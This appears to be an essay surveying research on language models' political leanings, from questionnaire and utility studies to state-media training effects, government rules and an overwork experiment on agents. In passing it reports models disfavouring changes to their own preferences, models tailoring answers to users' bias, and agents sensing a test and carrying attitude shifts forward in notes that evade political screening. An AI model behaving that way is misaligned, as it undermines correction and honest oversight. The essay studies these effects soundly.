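In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured many kinds of preference, including political ones. They made 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a kayak or seeing global poverty fall by 10%. They asked each question in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

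P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>)/√(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the mean utility of x is 1 higher than that of y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues worked backwards from the observed choices to the utilities that fitted them best.

The fit was better for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences of the kind the majority had in the three-voter example. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular. The consistency that Villarreal considered unrealistic in people therefore seems to increase as language models get larger.

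More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 possible US policies, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. They used a language model to simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and party averages, then compared these with the preferences of the models they were studying. Most of the models clustered together, consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.

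Other results bear on the argument that an AI would seize control to plan the economy. Larger models tended to give lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power through physical force. They also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, as we would expect from the drive to keep one's goals that Omohundro described. These are choices between imaginary outcomes, though, and a model with real power might act differently.

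Mazeika and colleagues then tried to change the preferences of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it to match the choices of a citizens' assembly. They simulated the assembly with a language model, using profiles drawn from US census data. After training, the Llama model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of test questions, up from 73.2%, and its political lean was visibly smaller, although the model was the same size.

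### Moderate, or just guessing?

A small model with a score near zero may have moderate opinions, or it may have none that a questionnaire can detect. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) investigated this with the Political Compass, an online test of 62 propositions. The test gives two scores between −10 and 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

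Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. For each model, they sampled 300 configurations of the test, which differed in language, instructions, answer labels, the order of the options and other details. They reversed the options in some configurations because a model that always picks the first one would otherwise score 4.36 on the social scale, which is fairly authoritarian, regardless of the propositions. After averaging over the different orders, a model that guesses or chooses by position scores zero on both scales.

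The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was close to zero. Its most likely answer pointed left on half of the economic propositions, the share expected from guessing. In the same family, the share rose to 56% with 4 billion parameters, 61% with 12 billion and 71% with 27 billion. Larger models gave left-leaning answers more consistently, but the smallest had no detectable lean, so the trend doesn't show a move from one political position to another.

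The same thing may have happened in the German quiz. A model that answered at random would agree with every party about half the time and score close to zero. If large and small models had the same lean but the small ones expressed it less reliably, the average score would rise with size. Debevc and colleagues used different models and a different test, so this is only a possible explanation of the German result.

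Random error could also account for some of the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found. If two models have identical preferences, but half of the variation in each model's measured utilities is random error, the correlation between those measured utilities will be only about 0.5. If the error falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to about 0.9, even though neither model's preferences have changed. But random error can't explain why the large models lean in the same direction.

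Wording matters for large models too. Changing the language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and telling the model to express the views of a persona moved them much more. Without a persona, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored −2.73 on the economic scale. It scored 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. A questionnaire therefore measures a model's default answers, which one short instruction may be enough to reverse.

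The default position can still be quite stable. Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, reports a test of 16 leading models by Unslop, a small laboratory that develops tools for detecting AI-generated content. Unslop gave each model the Political Compass test 30 times as written and 30 times with the propositions reversed. Fifteen models always landed in the left-libertarian quarter, and repeating the test moved a model's scores by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. The exception was Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, whose answers supported free markets in half of its runs and opposed them in the other half. The experimenter warned that the test was not fully rigorous, but Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also found a strong left-libertarian cluster when they gave three questionnaires to 26 models.

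Questionnaires have other faults that repeating them doesn't fix. A score of zero on the Political Compass needn't match the political centre of any country, as the LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* points out. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots, and two of them, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly refused to answer questions from political quizzes.

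### Do newer models keep moving left?

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, asked 27 models to write an essay on each Political Compass proposition, then had another model judge whether the essay agreed with it. They concluded that later models from most developers were further left. Their economic scores show how uneven the movement was:

| Developer | Economic scores, from older to newer models |
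|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2: −2.0; Llama 3: −4.6; Llama 4: −6.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: −3.0; GPT-4: −0.6; GPT-4o: −0.4; GPT-5-mini: −6.2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: −6.6; Gemini 1.5 Pro: −1.9; Gemini 2.0 Flash: −5.1 |

Meta's models moved steadily left, but OpenAI's moved towards the centre between GPT-3.5 and the much more capable GPT-4, stayed there for a while and then jumped left. If capability determined a model's politics, GPT-4 should have been further left than GPT-3.5. Meta made four of the seven models in the German study, including the two largest, so its results may partly reflect a trend at one company.

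Recent models don't all agree politically. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two of them to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. They agreed on fewer than one race in ten. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That may be so, but two highly capable models still gave nearly opposite answers to the same question.

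Other tests place the models differently because they measure something else. A Washington Post investigation counted how often chatbots gave arguments for only one side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%, and that even Grok leaned left more often than not.

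Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of Swedish politics that didn't force the models to choose an answer. Researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues. In about 148,000 texts, five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. Sweden's political middle may well be left of America's, so a model could be centrist in this study and left-leaning in an American one with the same answers.

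### Does telling the truth make a model left-wing?

Large models from several companies lean left on most of these tests. One explanation is that the facts favour the left, so a model that learns to tell the truth would move left. The most striking evidence for this comes from *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), which studied reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers.

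Fulay and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, which covered everyday facts, science, entries from Wikipedia and common misconceptions. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. The gap usually grew with model size.

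The training data contained very little political content, and Fulay and colleagues removed what they found. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style, such as using "not" more often. A crude model based only on short sequences of words reproduced the bias on one of the four collections but not clearly on the others, so the cause of the bias remained unknown.

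The reward models' scores do not show that the left is correct. The models scored left-leaning statements higher most strongly on trade unions, but they scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation, and anyone who treats the scores as a guide to the truth has to accept both results. Many political statements are also about what a government should do, which scientific facts alone cannot settle. The models may have learned from their original training text that some political views tend to appear alongside scientific writing, and then rewarded those views along with the science.

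Questions with known answers provide a better test. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. They picked out 1,056 on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. For example, the first group might expect a higher minimum wage to sustain employment, while the second would expect it to reduce hiring. The researchers then asked 20 models to predict the published result in the 878 cases where it matched one side's expectation.

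If models lean left only because the facts do, they should be equally accurate whichever side is right. But 17 of the 20 models were more accurate when the result favoured intervention. On average, they got 70.3% of those cases right and 59.8% of the others, and matching the questions for difficulty hardly reduced the gap. Their lean therefore made them misjudge some of the evidence. Part of the reason may be that 58% of the published results favoured intervention, so a model that had learned this pattern would do worse on the exceptions.

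The gap did not grow consistently with model size. In Meta's Llama family, it was about 9 percentage points with 1 billion parameters and 17 with 70 billion. In the Qwen family, it fell from about 20 points with 8 billion parameters to 15 with 32 billion. The newest models tended to have smaller gaps, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better when the result favoured markets. Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate of the 20 models and showed almost no political lean on this test, scoring about 83% on both kinds of question.

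### Must a harmless model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that models inevitably lean left when developers train them to be helpful, harmless and honest. Avoiding harm in practice means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are concerns of the left. Honesty means accepting the scientific consensus on matters like climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right are more likely to reject. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who call this lean a bias are in effect arguing against making AI safe.

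The argument explains fairly well why models reject racism and accept climate science. It doesn't show that the lean is inevitable, because people disagree about what counts as harm. A libertarian may see heavy taxation as harmful, and a conservative may see the decline of the family that way. Hagendorff notes that developers' guidelines leave out values like loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. But the developers chose to leave them out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's tendency to present both sides also seems neither harmful nor dishonest.

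The argument applies even less to economics. A model can honestly report what researchers know about nationalised railways and refuse to insult people, but neither honesty nor harmlessness determines whether it should favour public or private ownership.

Hagendorff thinks the lean enters during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour and the views it expresses. Mazeika and colleagues suspect it comes from pre-training, the earlier stage, in which different companies' models learn to predict much the same text. Unslop's experimenter also attributes the lean to this text, and suggests that it contains a lot of left-leaning material from Reddit and academic journals. Lee and colleagues found signs that both stages contribute. In two Qwen models, the gap in accuracy was already 10 to 12 percentage points before they were trained to follow instructions, and 16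 to 20 points afterwards.

Either explanation would make large models resemble one another, since they learn more from similar training, without any of them having reasoned its way to a political conclusion. The trend across sizes is therefore a finding only about models trained in similar ways. To learn about rational agents in general, researchers would need to train models on texts with very different politics and see whether the models' politics became more alike as the models got larger.

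### How far is a left-leaning score from communism?

A model can score well to the left on all of these tests without supporting common ownership. The German quiz bases its left-wing score only on agreement with the five parties in the Bundestag, so it can't distinguish a communist from someone who votes for Die Linke. In the economics test, "intervention" means policies like minimum wages, public health care and financial regulation, all of which exist in countries where most firms are private.

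The models in Unslop's test agreed that regulators should supervise how corporations treat the environment and that companies should be penalised for misleading the public. Someone who wanted to abolish private companies would have little long-term use for either rule. Antipov also describes the left-libertarian position as critical of planned economies, which makes it an unlikely position for a supporter of central planning.

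The states that called themselves communist in the twentieth century would belong in the authoritarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, and language models are bad at imitating people with those views. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi told models to write as people with various extreme views, and most were unable or unwilling to argue for authoritarian positions of the left or the right. When Debevc and colleagues assigned an authoritarian-left persona, the seven models above the smallest size gave left-wing answers to about 74% of the economic propositions, but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones. These models almost never refused to answer. One of them, still in character, rejected "an eye for an eye" and recommended rehabilitating criminals and dealing with the social causes of crime.

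## Can developers, laws or working conditions change a model's politics?

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and his group studied how language models advise voters in Japan. All of the models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to people with left-of-centre views, Hall told Gilson (2026) in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*. He attributes this to the fact that Japan's major news outlets had blocked AI models from accessing their articles, while the party runs a large, century-old newspaper with open archives.

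If Hall is right, the models would have given different advice had other newspapers allowed them access, even with no change in their intelligence. Other studies have looked for similar effects from what models read, who trains them, what instructions they get and what work they do.

### State media in the training text

Governments can influence models through their training text, perhaps without meaning to. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models, for long runs of words that also appeared in newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government or in an official app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned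 particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread to other sites.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model extra training on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted articles, other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, or random web pages. They then gave each version ordinary post-training in English. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably than the original almost 80% of the time. The original model called China an autocracy, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted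 articles called it a democracy.

Outside researchers can't retrain a commercial model with state media removed from its training data, so the evidence about those models is less direct. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, and nine assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%.

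Larger models showed a bigger difference between the two languages. A language model judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable in 72.6% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. If greater capability led models towards one set of political views, the language of the question should affect larger models less, but here it affected them more.

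The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. The less free a country's press was, the more strongly answers in that language tended to favour its government, compared with answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, but the result fits the Llama experiment.

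### Models from different countries

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in January 2026) compared 19 models by where they came from, which included the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. The same model then rated how positive or negative each description was in a new conversation. Since the researchers didn't ask for an opinion of the figures, this is closer to how people normally use chatbots than a political quiz is.

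Buyl and colleagues also tagged the figures with the causes they were associated with. Western models were relatively favourable to figures tagged with human rights, equality or minority groups, and relatively critical of those tagged with nationalisation or Marxism. Russian models were relatively favourable to figures tagged with nationalisation or Marxism. Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more highly than American models answering in English did, and rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists less highly.

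Models from companies in the same country differed too. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures and Grok the least, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fairly close to Grok. In China, Baidu's model, which seems to be aimed at the domestic market, favoured figures associated with central planning, while Alibaba's more internationally oriented Qwen was more favourable to those associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups.

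The study shows that models differ in line with their makers' outlook, but it can't explain why, because few companies publish enough about their training. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*) that each effect may be fairly small. De Bie expects the effects to matter because so many people will use these systems.

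Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the cause by testing models from seven companies before and after post-training. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles to separate bias about a country from bias against whoever fired first. Although Qwen 2.5 had learned mainly from Chinese text, it was close to neutral about China before post-training. Afterwards it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

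After post-training, all three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. Six of the seven therefore moved in the direction one would expect from their makers' region, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance one time in eight. Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. There is therefore much better evidence that post-training can create a national bias than that it usually does.

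Their title also goes too far if it means that training text doesn't matter. In the Llama experiment, the text caused the slant, which survived post-training. Most of Qwen's slant appeared during post-training. Developers can apparently change a model's politics at either stage, as researchers also found when they retrained a model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly.

### Instructions and personas

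A company can change a chatbot's politics without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot usually receives before the user's first message. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Waight and colleagues mention that its developer, xAI, acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised. That July, xAI itself instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. It removed the instruction within days, after Grok had praised Hitler.

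The July change is the clearer example of a company deliberately adjusting a model's politics, and it shows how imprecise such adjustments can be. Both changes took a few lines of text. Whatever politics Grok had learned in training, it hadn't reasoned its way to a position that would withstand new instructions.

Users can have a similar effect by giving a model a character to play, as Debevc and colleagues did with their Marxist and laissez-faire personas. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, giving seven open models the Political Compass test with 200,000 personas. Each persona was a short description of an invented person's role, background and interests, and some versions of the test added an explicit political label. The models gave more than 260 million answers in total.

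Even without a political label, the personas spread the scores of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters over between 14% and 35% of the political compass. For models with at least 70 billion, the scores covered up to 49%. Adding a right-wing authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. With a left-libertarian label, the largest models all moved as intended, but three of the four smallest moved the wrong way on economics. This label's effect may have been less consistent partly because most models already lean left-libertarian, which leaves less room to move them further.

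This helps explain how larger models can have a clearer default lean and also be easier to steer away from it. They are better at working out what an imagined person would say, and the default chatbot is one more character whose views they have learned to express. The personas were synthetic and the answers multiple-choice, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary conversations change a model's politics. But such changes do happen without an assigned character. In *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, La Banca (2026) reports that all 21 models tested by Brazilian researchers adjusted what they said to match the user's bias.

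### What China and the United States require

Governments have begun to make demands about models' politics, starting with China. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values", according to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including foreign ones, but not systems that an organisation uses only internally.

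A model could follow this rule without being communist. The twelve official core socialist values include prosperity, patriotism, equality and the rule of law, but not common ownership or planned production. China also has a large private sector, and some of the companies that must follow the rule are privately owned. In practice, the rule protects the government more than it promotes any theory of property. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes China's AI regulations as an extension of its digital censorship, which requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content.

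The measures are still in force, and China has been adding to them. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (September 2026) reported on a national campaign that had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content. Most of its targets, such as fake news and impersonation, had little to do with socialism. But the regulator also said that four of the country's main chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, now had stricter review of their training text and answers. Further rules for AI services that imitate human companions, including content restrictions, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures*.

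On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be politically neutral. The order does not stop companies from selling the public chatbots with any politics they like. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out the order's two principles. Models must be truthful and admit uncertainty when people ask for facts, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

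That order is also in force, though officials have softened parts of it in practice. Vought's memo gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the government extends it. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, made a new contract clause mandatory from 19 October 2026. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency cut most references to "unbiased AI principles" after two rounds of public comments. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation complained that nobody knows exactly what that means. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October, which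 calls compliance mandatory.

McSherry's complaint points to a problem with any rule of this kind, because the political centre differs from country to country. De Bie doubts that anyone can define neutrality. Buyl and colleagues would rather have governments require openness about design choices and prevent monopolies. The American rules include some openness, since Vought's memo lets an agency ask whether a company has modified its model to comply with another government's regulations, such as Article 4.

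It is hard to tell how much either government's demand has changed the models, because nobody can compare them with versions made without it. Chinese rules might explain Qwen's strong preference for China, but the other three Chinese companies in Bladon and Bent's study were under the same rules, and their models were close to neutral or slightly critical of China.

### Does overwork make agents Marxist?

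The experiment that comes closest to showing an AI turning towards communism involved no ideological instructions. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026) gave AI agents dull office work and then asked about their politics. Each agent was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They varied four factors and tested every combination.

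| What varied | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Work | The manager accepted the summary quickly with specific comments, or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining why |
| Pay | Equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip, or a rule that gave more to a system operated by a human |
| Manager | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

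Afterwards, each agent used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate its agreement with political statements about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, trade unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to their AIs. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

The repeated rejections lowered the agents' stated faith in the system. After the tedious work, they agreed more strongly that society needs radical restructuring, and this was the largest change in their answers. The words "unionize" and "hierarchy" best distinguished their writing from that of agents with easy work. Pay and the manager's manners did not change their answers much.

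The average change of opinion was small, about 2% to 5% of the scale, or 0.1 to 0.3 points. It looks larger as a Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers. The largest effect was −0.6, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If that corresponds to a shift of 0.3 points, the typical spread was only half a point. Assuming the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen overworked agent would express less faith in the system than a randomly chosen agent with easy work about two times in three, so the effect is fairly easy to detect.

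Other effects appeared only in Sonnet, initially the least progressive of the three models. After the rejections, its answers were more critical of inequality and more supportive of redistribution, trade unions and fair treatment of models by AI companies. Answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not change noticeably on these subjects. Doubting the system and wanting it restructured, without greater support for redistribution, is as compatible with libertarianism as with Marxism.

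### Notes for the next worker

An agent normally forgets such an experience when the session ends. But many agents now write notes for later sessions, so Hall, Imas and Nguyen ran a follow-up of 320 sessions to test whether the change could outlast a session. They asked agents to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves working in a different setting. One overworked Gemini agent advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the work. Those whose notes came from overworked agents expressed less faith in the system on average, even though their own manager had treated their work reasonably.

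The notes rarely mentioned politics, so a company that searched them for political statements would probably miss the problem. Hall, Imas and Nguyen call the follow-up preliminary because it was small.

### Playing the part of a tired worker

A reader of the study objected that the agents had completed a familiar pattern, the frustrated worker under a bad manager. People's class consciousness depends on having a body, needing an income and sharing interests with others, and none of this applies to the agents. Hall, Imas and Nguyen largely agree. They say the agents were role-playing "in a sense" and don't claim that the agents are conscious. Hall later told Gilson that the overworked agents had taken on the persona of a typical Reddit user who is sceptical of American capitalism.

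This explanation fits the persona studies, where a description with no political label was enough to change a model's answers. It may also explain why the rejections mattered more than pay. The agents learned what everyone had earned from a message after the task, whereas the rejections took up much of the conversation. If a model continues a text in keeping with what came before, six pointless revisions should affect its answers far more than one message about unfair pay.

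Overworked agents had longer conversations, more rejections and worse explanations than the others, so there is some doubt about which of these they were responding to. A third group given six rounds of friendly, specific corrections would show whether length alone has an effect. Hall, Imas and Nguyen also found clear signs in the agents' writing that some knew they were in a study, and an agent that guesses the purpose of an experiment may supply the expected result. The researchers ran the Sonnet sessions three times, but a replication by another team, with newer models and the third group, would be more informative.

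We also don't know whether the change affects anything except opinions. Hall asks, for example, whether an agent that summarises the news every day would write different summaries if it became more Marxist. His group had not yet tested this in June 2026. If overworked agents rejected more insurance claims or did careless work, their employers would care little whether the attitude behind it was sincere.

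Such role-playing is very different from instrumental reasoning towards communism. The agents' task was to summarise a document. Neither redistribution nor a trade union would have helped them do that, since the questions came after the work was over and the answers could not change anything. An agent that reasoned about its own advantage should have cared about its pay and, above all, about the warning that it might be shut down. Yet the researchers identify the nature of the work as the main cause of the differences.

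The experiment doesn't support the argument from intelligence either. Both groups contained the same models with the same abilities, and they gave different answers because of how a fictional manager had treated them. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. It is hard to explain as the overworked agents discovering the truth about capitalism, unless having six summaries rejected gave them good evidence about it.

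Researchers could test for instrumental reasoning directly. They could give agents a goal that requires computing time, then tell some that they would get more of it under common ownership of the computers and others that they would get more under private ownership. The agents would then vote on who should own the computers. Agents that reasoned instrumentally would vote for whichever system gave them more time, however their manager had treated them. Agents playing the part of a tired worker might vote for common ownership even when it left them with less.
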